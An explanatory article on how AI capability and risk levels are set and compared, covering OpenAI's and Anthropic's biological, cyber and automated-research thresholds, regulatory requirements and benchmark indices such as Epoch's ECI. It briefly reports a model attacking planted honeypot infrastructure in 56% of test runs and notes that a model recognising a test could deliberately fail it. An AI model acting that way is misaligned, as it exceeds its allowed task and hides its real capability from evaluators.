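# How AI capability and risk levels are defined and compared through evaluation suites

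## What does it mean to say an AI system has reached a level?

AI developers and outside testers often summarize what a system can do by assigning it a level. The level may be a word, such as "High" biological capability, or a number, such as a score of 150 on a capability index, which combines many test results into one figure. Another numerical level is a time horizon. A time horizon of 16 hours means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours. Developers use levels to decide which safeguards a system needs before release, and outsiders use them to compare systems. A level depends on which tests evaluators choose, how they run them and how they interpret the scores, so two evaluators can assign the same system different levels.

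In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and treated it as "High" in biological and chemical capability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, contains the tests, the scores and most of the reasoning behind this rating, so readers can examine how OpenAI reached it.

### One rating, step by step

A level is defined first by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, classes a model as High if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices who want to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. Such an ability is called a capability threshold, meaning that once a model has it, the developer must add safeguards or stop.

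Nobody can safely test that sentence word for word, so OpenAI tests something narrower. Its working hypothesis is that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, above all the hands-on knowledge needed to work out why an experiment failed. OpenAI uses four benchmarks to test for that skill. Each benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators can run on many AI systems. The benchmarks, experts' attempts to get harmful help from an AI system, and earlier laboratory studies make up an evaluation suite, a collection of tests whose results people interpret together.

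| Benchmark | Tasks | Cut-off | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 questions, some with images | 31%, roughly the 80th percentile of 36 virology experts | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 short-answer questions on errors planted in published lab protocols | 54%, the 80th percentile of 19 PhD scientists | 41.4% | 45.4% |
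| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 multiple-choice questions | 80%, the score of the experts' most common answers | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 short-answer questions on 52 lab protocols that are not online | 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 PhD experts | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Testing conditions matter as much as the questions. Elicitation refers to the prompts, tools, computing budget and extra training that testers use to bring out a system's best performance. OpenAI tried several methods and still describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompts or longer runs might bring out more. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry's Frontier Model Forum, recommends matching the effort that a realistic adversary could make with the money and techniques available. This standard is sensible, but it makes the result depend on a guess about adversaries.

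OpenAI then used judgement to turn the scores into a level, rather than counting passes. Astra cleared three of the four cut-offs, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High as a precaution. It added that further laboratory studies might change this conclusion, and that two of the three benchmarks Astra passed may be saturated, meaning that strong models all score too well for the results to tell them apart. OpenAI is considering retiring both, which would leave one pass and one miss.

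The last step is to apply the safeguards that the level requires. Under the OpenAI policy, a High model needs safeguards against misuse before external release, and security controls while the company is still developing it. A model at the next level up, Critical, needs safeguards during development whether or not the company plans to release it.

How far do four scores support a claim about novices and weapons? Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give a compact way to think about this. They break a benchmark into a problem, a standard dataset with a part held back for testing, a scoring metric and a public ranking, and they write the step from scores to conclusions as

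M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) stands for the measurements on a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inference somebody wants to draw. If the test questions are independent of the model, are drawn at random from one population, and are numerous enough, the score estimates how the model would do on more questions of the same kind. Any wider claim needs more assumptions. For Astra's High rating, A includes the assumptions that laboratory troubleshooting is what holds novices back, that written questions track skill at the bench, and that a model that outscores four in five PhD scientists can pass its knowledge on to a beginner. These may all be true, but the scores cannot establish any of them.

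### Capability, behaviour and risk

The third row of the table shows that Astra answered 63.3% of the tacit-knowledge questions correctly, short of the 80% cut-off. OpenAI still counts the test as a pass because it scored each question that Astra refused or deflected as a success. On 60 questions, the percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, leaves refused questions out of the count in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). That method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%.

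All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. A user who types the questions in gets 38 useful answers, while someone who finds a way around the refusals might get as many as 54. Astra would reach the cut-off of 48 if it could correctly answer 10 of the 16 questions it refused. That seems likely given its accuracy on the others, unless the questions that trigger refusals are also the hard ones. A cleaner method is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which hasn't been trained to refuse. OpenAI did this for its Critical-level biology tests, but for the High-level tests it adjusted the score calculation instead.

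A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions when it is trying, whereas behaviour is what it usually does. A system can become more capable of something while doing it less often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about Astra's hacking abilities, describes a test in which models faced very hard hacking tasks alongside a honeypot, a planted opportunity to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, pursued the planted targets in 56% of runs. Astra never did, although it is better at hacking.

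Risk depends on two further things, safeguards and access. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor that OpenAI released in November 2026, in several configurations of the same underlying model. One benchmark measures how well an AI agent can evade the screening meant to catch dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. A version with no biological safeguards refused nothing and scored 69.8%. All three configurations with full production safeguards refused every request. An early version refused only 2.1% of requests. Its external filters were off, but its own training to refuse should still have worked. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an update that refused every request.

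The model's knowledge barely changed across these versions, with the four variants on SecureBio's chart scoring between about 59% and 62% on its virology test. But the versions differed in how much of that knowledge a person could get at. The weak early version matters even though production filters would have blocked the same requests. SecureBio points out that attackers may trick their way past filters and that a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

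A risk level rates how much harm a system could cause or enable, given its capabilities, its safeguards and who has access. OpenAI's High and Critical are capability levels, although "Critical" sounds like a statement about danger. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity and, in the same post, that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. OpenAI released the model two days later, at first limiting access to its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Evaluators often deliberately turn safeguards off when they measure capability. For *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and it warns that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment.

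Uplift, a concept intermediate between capability and risk, is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. A trial measures it directly. The Frontier Model Forum describes studies in which novices work through a simulated chain of steps toward a weapon, some with access to a model and some without. If 20% of novices succeed alone and 30% succeed with the model, the uplift is ten percentage points. A model can score highly on a written test but give little uplift, because a beginner may not know what to ask, or may understand the answer and still fail in the lab.

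### What kind of number is a level?

Some claims about levels make sense only if the underlying scale has the right structure. Places in a race, for example, form an ordinal scale, which records only order. The winner may have finished a hundredth of a second ahead of the runner-up, who may have finished a minute ahead of the third runner. Relabelling the places loses no information as long as the order stays the same.

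OpenAI's levels are ordinal, so their average has no meaning. GPT-6 Astra is Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and below High in AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. If these levels are coded as 2, 1 and 0, Astra's average is 1, which is High. If they are coded as 5, 1 and 0, which preserves the order, the average is 2, which is above High. OpenAI's definitions give no reason to prefer either coding. Two systems at the same level may also differ in capability. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol the same ratings for cybersecurity and biology, but we can't tell from those ratings which of the two is better at hacking.

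Degrees Celsius form an interval scale. Equal steps mean equal differences in temperature, so a rise from 10° to 20° is the same size as a rise from 20° to 30°. But 20° is not twice as warm as 10°, because the zero point is only a convention. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68° and 50°. Converting between interval scales means applying y = ax + b with a positive a, which preserves comparisons between differences but not ratios between values.

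Kilograms form a ratio scale, which has a true zero. Converting kilograms to another unit only involves multiplying by a constant (y = ax), so a 10 kg sack weighs twice as much as a 5 kg sack whether they are measured in kilograms or pounds.

Scoring twice as high on a test does not mean being twice as capable. Astra got 55.8% on the virology test and the average expert got 22.1%, so Astra answered about two and a half times as many questions correctly. But that ratio depends on which questions are in the test. If 100 easy questions that everybody gets right were added to the original 322, the ratio would drop from 2.5 to about 1.6, though nobody's knowledge of virology would have changed. A claim that one system is "twice as capable" as another needs some argument, beyond the percentages themselves, that the scale measures capability in the way kilograms measure weight.

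### Three ways to fix a level

OpenAI defines its High level with a written description and uses tests as evidence of whether a system has reached it. The description can stay the same when the tests change. For example, OpenAI is replacing two of its three older benchmarks for the Critical biological level, but its description of that level has hardly changed since 2025. The drawback is that someone must judge how each new benchmark relates to the description. OpenAI admits that choosing a cut-off for the three replacement benchmarks is difficult, and it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

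An evaluator can instead define a level by a score on an agreed suite, as capability indices do. Two laboratories that run the same suite should then arrive at the same level without having to interpret a description, although the Frontier Model Forum notes that developers can set up and score the same benchmark inconsistently. Choosing the suite also takes judgement, and the same score on a different suite does not represent the same level.

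The remaining method is to compare the system with a reference, which may be another system or a group of people. The Frontier Model Forum describes clearing a new model because it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than a model that developers already consider safe. Time horizons are based on comparison with people. When people are the reference, the result depends heavily on who they were. The cut-off on TroubleshootingBench, for example, is the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, which is close to the third-best expert's score, and a different group of 12 could easily have changed it.

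In practice, ratings combine these methods. Astra's High level is defined in words, but most of the cut-offs for it come from the scores of a few dozen scientists. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI includes the comparison in the definition by rating a model High if its effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024.

Whatever the method, the usefulness of a level depends partly on when a comparison between systems is well defined. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra about three points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on virology and modestly ahead on human pathogens, but behind on molecular biology and highly specialised biological knowledge. Whether the newer model has more biological capability overall depends on how much weight each test is given, and different weights could reverse the result.

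A test's scores can also rely on predictions that may be wrong. One of the benchmarks that OpenAI is retiring has models design DNA sequences that should bind strongly to certain proteins. The scores come from BPNet, a family of neural networks that predict binding, rather than from laboratory experiments. A model can therefore do well by imitating BPNet's mistakes, and its score measures skill in biology only to the extent that BPNet's predictions are right.

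## How do companies and regulators define risk levels?

A company that sets a risk threshold starts with a scenario in which someone uses its model to cause a disaster, or the model causes one by itself. As OpenAI did with Astra, the company then describes the ability that the scenario requires, tests the model, judges the results, and decides on safeguards. Most of the difficulty is in judging the results, because the tests usually cover only part of the scenario.

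Biological weapons show why. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, split a biological attack into six stages, from planning through to delivery and evading detection. If pᵢ is the probability of getting through stage i after succeeding at all the earlier ones, the probability of completing the attack is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

Suppose a model's good advice on planning raises p₁ from 30% to 90%, while the other five stages together have a 0.01% chance of success. P, the overall chance of success, triples, but only from 0.003% to 0.009%. This calculation may understate the risk, since attackers often have several routes through a stage and need only one to work. Anterola and colleagues also think that biological design tools and automated laboratories are already eroding the practical barriers.

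Existing tests mostly measure planning and parts of the third stage, in which the attacker modifies the agent. Evaluators have no agreed tests for formulation or delivery. A company that wants to know whether its model makes the whole attack more likely therefore has good evidence about the early stages but little about the later ones.

### The wording of the thresholds

The table paraphrases three companies' thresholds. Anthropic's come from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on July 8, 2026. OpenAI's come from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated April 2025. Google DeepMind's come from version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, as Anterola and colleagues reproduce them.

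| Company | Known biological or chemical threats | Novel threats | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and deploy weapons that could do catastrophic damage ("CB-1") | Stands in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit ("CB-2") | None |
| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis cycle unaided | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws. Critical: does so against many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
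| Google DeepMind | Gives actors with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

OpenAI defines its thresholds by what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines them by how much harm would follow. A model could meet OpenAI's High threshold for cyber capability but not Google DeepMind's cyber threshold if, for instance, attackers had little use for the new ability.

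The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares expert-level help with what people could do using the best models of 2023. Anthropic's CB-1 has no baseline. The fixed dates matter because a company that used whatever is freely available today as its baseline would compare each new model only with the last one. It could then keep finding "no meaningful uplift" while the total help available kept growing.

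Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 listed sophisticated cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but left the threshold undecided, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues show the effect by comparing two models from April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High and introduced the safeguards for that level, while nothing in Anthropic's policy applied to Mythos Preview, the stronger attacker. Anthropic does take precautions, such as limiting direct access to a later model, Mythos 5.1, to vetted users, but no cyber threshold in its policy requires it to.

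One of Anthropic's thresholds depends partly on how a model is used, not just on its capability. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe. A model that falls below this threshold as a chatbot could meet it if it were used to help train its own successor.

### Ruling out and ruling in

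Testers can often show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but rarely that it has one. If guiding a novice through a biological attack requires being able to answer textbook virology questions, then a model that fails those questions can't guide the novice, and the company can stop testing for that ability. But a model that passes might still be unable to help when lab work goes wrong.

Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. Say a company puts the chance that its model has the dangerous ability at 20%. A model with the ability would pass an easy test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule,

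P(ability | fail) = (0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 3%

P(ability | pass) = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 28%

A model that fails the test almost certainly lacks the ability, while a pass changes the estimate by eight points. This calculation assumes that the model is trying, since a model that recognises a test can deliberately fail one it could pass.

Easy tests suit weak models, but once a model passes them all, the company needs tests closer to the real scenario, which are expensive and noisy. Anthropic has run trials that score laboratory protocols written with and without a model's help. According to Anterola and colleagues, the uplift was 1.82 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times with Opus 4.5, just under the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set beforehand. Experts then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and it made more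 critical errors. These trials were small and reported no confidence intervals, so I wouldn't put much weight on the gap between 1.97 and 2.

The same thing has happened with automated AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) decided that Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that less would depend on whether a model crossed the threshold.

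### Treating a model as High

When OpenAI and Anthropic could neither rule out a risk level nor establish that a model had reached it, they have usually applied the safeguards for that level without asserting that the model has reached it. This is what "treated as High" means. They do this because missing safeguards might contribute to a catastrophe, whereas unneeded ones annoy some legitimate users.

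In 2025, OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology while stating that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. It did the same with GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and, as described above, with GPT-6 Astra in September. By GPT-5.5, OpenAI was taking High as given and, according to Anterola and colleagues, presenting its biological and cyber tests as a way of ruling out Critical, the next level up.

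Astra's cyber rating changed faster. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, although it had rated the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. While testing continued, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training. Twenty-five days later, it announced that Astra had reached Critical.

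Anthropic's first such decision concerned Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Anthropic reported in the model's *System card* (2025) that it could not rule out the relevant uplift, and released the model under a stricter package of safeguards called ASL-3. It has kept this approach since, treating Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. Its wording is firmer for Mythos 5.1, which it judges to have those capabilities.

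Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2, the upper threshold, and does not treat the model as having crossed it. At the lower threshold, uncertainty led Anthropic to assign the higher rating instead. This difference may be right, since a small doubt and a large one call for different responses. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the evidence on Mythos 5.1, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties and to run more trials with people. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May 2026.

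Precaution also makes a rating less informative, because the label "treated as High" covers both models that have the ability and models that have only passed every test that could have ruled the ability out.

### When the wording is too loose

Some thresholds were themselves unclear, so better tests would not have settled every case. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic admitted that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed even the lower threshold, CB-1. The upper threshold, CB-2, was even less clear. At the time, a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to make and deploy weapons far more damaging than COVID-19.

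Read literally, that wording covers a great deal of software. A model that saves an expert team several weeks of reading and coding has helped it significantly, even if the team would have succeeded anyway. In the card, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic accepted that on this reading Opus 4.7 and "many models already" provided significant help. All of them would then have crossed the upper threshold. Anthropic said that this reading did not match the risks it cared about, concluded that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording.

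Version 3.3 revised the CB-2 threshold on May 26, 2026. A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model, instead of recruiting one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, to design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish. This requires more than the "significant" help in the old threshold, but the harm need only be comparable with COVID-19 or worse, rather than far beyond it. Changing a threshold after models have met it as worded invites suspicion. Still, specialists can use evidence to argue about whom the team would otherwise have had to hire, which they mostly can't do about whether help is "significant". CB-1 still uses the phrase "significantly help".

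### Would numbers be clearer?

Anthropic has had to rewrite its threshold for automated AI research repeatedly, even though it includes numbers that should make the wording more precise. The company will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company will also consider it met if AI progress runs at double its earlier rate, the automation of research is a plausible main cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

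Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81, not 18. Doubling the rate is also different from doubling researchers' productivity, which may not produce twice the progress. The April 2026 revision made this distinction explicit after readers found the earlier text ambiguous.

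The July revision addressed a harder case. Suppose progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI, but AI's contribution keeps it at ninefold. By the measure in Anthropic's example, AI has doubled the rate, because ninefold growth equals two successive threefold increases. But the observed rate hasn't changed. Anthropic decided that this case would not count, because the threshold is meant to identify runaway acceleration and a steady trend may continue without speeding up. That choice is defensible, but it means AI could account for half of the progress without meeting the threshold. Anthropic also says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

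The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a sixfold safety buffer between current models and a dangerous capability, so that tests would give warning in time. Anthropic removed the requirement in October 2024. Its review of the policy's first year found that the evaluations in one area were not designed to establish the buffer, and that existing methods could not predict such a buffer with confidence.

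Other companies have tied triggers directly to benchmark scores. In its 2024 *AGI Readiness Policy*, Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, chose a score of 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive-programming problems. If its models passed that score, Magic would have to put a full system of dangerous-capability tests in place before substantial further development. Anyone can check such a trigger, but a model can pass it by improving only at competitive programming. The score can therefore prompt dangerous-capability tests, but it doesn't measure danger.

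xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 set targets for how its deployed systems behave rather than how capable they are. It aimed for them to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, and for a dishonesty rate below one half on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie. A very capable model that reliably refuses restricted queries would meet the first target, and so would a model too weak to help an attacker.

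Verbal thresholds describe the real concern directly, but people can disagree about whether a model has reached them. Numerical thresholds remove that disagreement, though it can still be disputed whether the number tracks the concern. Given how quickly benchmarks saturate, the companies' preference for verbal thresholds seems reasonable to me, but only where outsiders can see how the companies judge whether a model has reached them.

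### Who decides, and what follows

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a risk assessment. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the assessment if its argument relies heavily on risks that other developers' models already pose. Anthropic publishes these assessments as Risk Reports every three to six months. It requires an outside review if a report covers a model over the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. It also requires an outside review whenever the Trust asks for one.

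Outsiders do not always accept a company's judgement of risk. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the argument did not adequately support this claim. The risk may still have been very low.

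The link between ratings and safeguards has also loosened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed, in the first version of its policy, to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. For CB-1, the plan and the recommendation are nearly the same. Anthropic plans to keep its ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and controls on who may bypass them.

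For CB-2, Anthropic now commits to less than it recommends for the industry. It recommends that developers be able to withstand even well-resourced attackers, which would probably mean security near the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. For its own models, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, and work with policymakers on detecting threats early. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead.

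Companies' policies share a general structure more than a common standard. According to Anterola and colleagues, METR compared twelve of them in 2025 and found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Nine specified how often to run evaluations, and all twelve had some mechanism for accountability.

### What regulators ask for

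Governments have mostly told companies to set their own risk levels. Under the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 2024, companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. California's SB 53 sets numerical thresholds for harm, defining a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars in damage. But it doesn't specify what test score corresponds to such a risk.

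The safety chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks providers to define tiers for the main systemic risks, including cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, though a provider may add the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. The provider must define at least one tier above any that the model has already reached.

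In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It argued that capability thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels. That may well be true of the abilities, but it is harder for a company to adjust a tier to suit a test result when the tier was defined in advance.

The EU code still leaves the content of the tiers to the provider, and companies have built on their existing frameworks. When OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the European code and Californian law, it kept its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anterola and colleagues point out that in California, a developer faces penalties for failing to follow its own framework rather than for missing a shared standard. A company that sets vague thresholds therefore has fewer specific commitments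 to break than one that sets precise ones.

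## How are many test scores turned into one capability number?

Companies and regulators mostly describe their risk thresholds in words, whereas capability indices combine results from tests that differ in subject, difficulty and scoring into one number. The simplest method is to average the results. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), produced by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, instead estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together.

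### Averaging the scores

*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, describes a weighted average called the Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

| Category | Evaluation | What the model does | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | Produces documents for simulated business projects | 15% |
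| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | Carries out workflows across business apps | 5% |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | Answers questions about long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes the code of open-source projects | 15% |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes tasks on a computer's command line | 10% |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | Does the same with scientific tasks | 15% |
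| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | Solves research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience | Answers 3,000 factual questions | 10% for accuracy, 5% for a low hallucination rate |
| General | HLE-Diamond | Answers 1,000 hard questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge | 10% |

Each result enters the average as a number between 0 and 1. A model that improves from 40% to 50% on FrontierCode gains 0.10 × 15 = 1.5 index points, regardless of its scores on the other tests.

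In AA-Briefcase, AI judges compare the models' work in pairs, and Artificial Analysis turns the results into Elo ratings, like those of chess players, rather than percentages. To include a rating in the average, the company subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and limits the result to between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points to a model's index score. If the company divided by 1,500 instead, the same lead would add a full point.

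Some components reward behaviour as well as capability. A model that declined to answer every AA-Omniscience question would never hallucinate, so it would get the five points for a low hallucination rate even if it knew none of the answers.

An average is easy to check by hand, but it can understate differences between models when tests are saturated. If two models score 98% and 99% on a test with a 10% weight, that test adds only 0.1 points to the gap between their index scores. Even if the better model were far more capable, a perfect score would raise that to only 0.2 points.

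Artificial Analysis deals with this by replacing tests. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, version 4.0 dropped three tests that leading models had largely mastered and added less familiar ones, and the top model, GPT-5.2, scored 51. In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and changed the weights. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded one of the tests and the AI models that do the grading. Scores rose slightly even though the models being tested were the same. Claude Opus 5 led with 63.

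By November, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, according to *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026). The model averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task, neither of which affects the score. The top scores of 51, 63 and 65 come from different versions of the index, so they don't show 14 points of progress. Raschka says in *AA Intelligence Index* that he therefore checks the index version before updating the scores in his model gallery.

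Missing results can also make an average misleading. Suppose evaluators run model A only on an easy test, where it scores 90%, and model B only on a hard one, where it scores 40%. Averaging the available results puts A far ahead, although B might have scored 99% on the easy test.

Answers can also be missing for some questions within a test. Claude Fable 5's safety filters blocked some benchmark questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, evaluators could either score a blocked question as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer it. Artificial Analysis recorded the older model answering roughly 8% of tasks. If those tasks carried 8% of the weight, counting them as failures could have lowered Fable 5's score by up to eight index points. By comparison, the top three models in version 4.0 of the index were three points apart.

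### Placing models and tests on one scale

Schools and examination boards faced the missing-results problem long before AI developers did, because they had to compare students who sat different exams. They use item response models, which estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty from the same table of results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using whole benchmarks in place of single exam questions. The ECI is the public, regularly updated version of their work.

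Each model m has a capability C_m. Each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a discrimination α_b, which is how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The formula is

expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The curve is S-shaped. It is close to 0 when x is very negative, equals one half at x = 0, and approaches 1 when x is large. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should therefore score 50%.

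Ho and colleagues chose this curve because scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and they expected scores between those limits to rise roughly in line with capability. Real benchmarks don't fit it perfectly. For example, random guessing gets about 25% on a test with four options per question, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

To get from a score s back to a position on the scale, we turn the formula around:

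C_m − D_b = (1/α_b) × ln(s / (1 − s))

On a benchmark with discrimination α = 1, a score of 88% gives ln(0.88/0.12) ≈ 2, which places the model about 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty. A score of 27% gives ln(0.27/0.73) ≈ −1, or about 1 unit below it, so the two models are about 3 units apart. If α were 0.5, the same scores would put them about 6 units apart, so converting scores into distances requires an estimate of α.

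Discrimination varies a lot between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two that have the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. On ARC-AGI, which has a discrimination of 0.21, a model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from an expected score of 20% to one of 80%. On WeirdML, which has a discrimination of 0.08, a model needs about 35 more. ARC-AGI is better at separating models whose ECI scores are close to 145.4, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range.

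*A benchmark is a sensor* attributes this trade-off to how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, the benchmark is very sensitive, but only to a narrow range of capability. If their difficulty varies widely, the benchmark covers a wider range, but few questions test any particular level, so the results are noisier. Adding questions helps in both cases.

The same capability should produce very different scores on tests of different difficulty. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* lists GPT-5 mini, run at medium effort, with an ECI of about 142. The model scored 78% on competition mathematics problems and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark. The formula can estimate the model's capability from either score alone, whereas an average would misrepresent it unless both scores were included.

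The formula also reduces the harm from saturated tests. When a model's capability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts almost the same score for a wide range of capabilities, so that benchmark has little influence on the estimate. Most of the information comes from tests on which the model scores in the middle of the range.

### Fitting everything at once

The capabilities, difficulties and discriminations all have to come from the scores. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every discrimination at 1, and use the formula to predict all the scores they have. An algorithm then adjusts all the parameters together to make this total as small as possible:

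sum of (actual score − predicted score)² + penalty

The penalty, which statisticians call regularisation, grows with the squares of the parameters. Suppose a model scores 100% on every test it takes. Without the penalty, there is no best estimate of its capability, because a higher estimate always brings the predicted scores slightly closer to 100%. With the penalty, the estimate stops rising when the improvement in fit no longer outweighs the added penalty. The drawback is that regularisation also pulls other estimates towards zero, especially those based on little data.

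Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each parameter instead of one best value. The analyst starts with assumptions about the parameters, called priors, and updates them using the scores. Epoch AI's priors for capability and difficulty are flat over a wide range, so every value in that range starts out equally likely. The prior for discrimination is tighter and makes extreme values unlikely unless the data support them, which is part of what regularisation did in the original method.

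The newer method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If μ is the expected score and n_b is the benchmark's standard deviation at an expected score of 50%, then

standard deviation = 2n_b × √(μ(1 − μ))

If a benchmark's standard deviation is 10 percentage points at a score of 50%, it falls to 6 points at 90% and about 2 points at 99%.

### Linking models that never took the same test

Fitting all the scores together lets evaluators compare models that have no test in common. Suppose they ran an old model only on benchmark X and a new model only on benchmark Y, and both scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on X and 27% on Y. If α = 1 for both benchmarks, the third model's capability is 2 units above X's difficulty and 1 unit below Y's. Y is therefore 3 units harder than X, so the new model is 3 units ahead of the old one.

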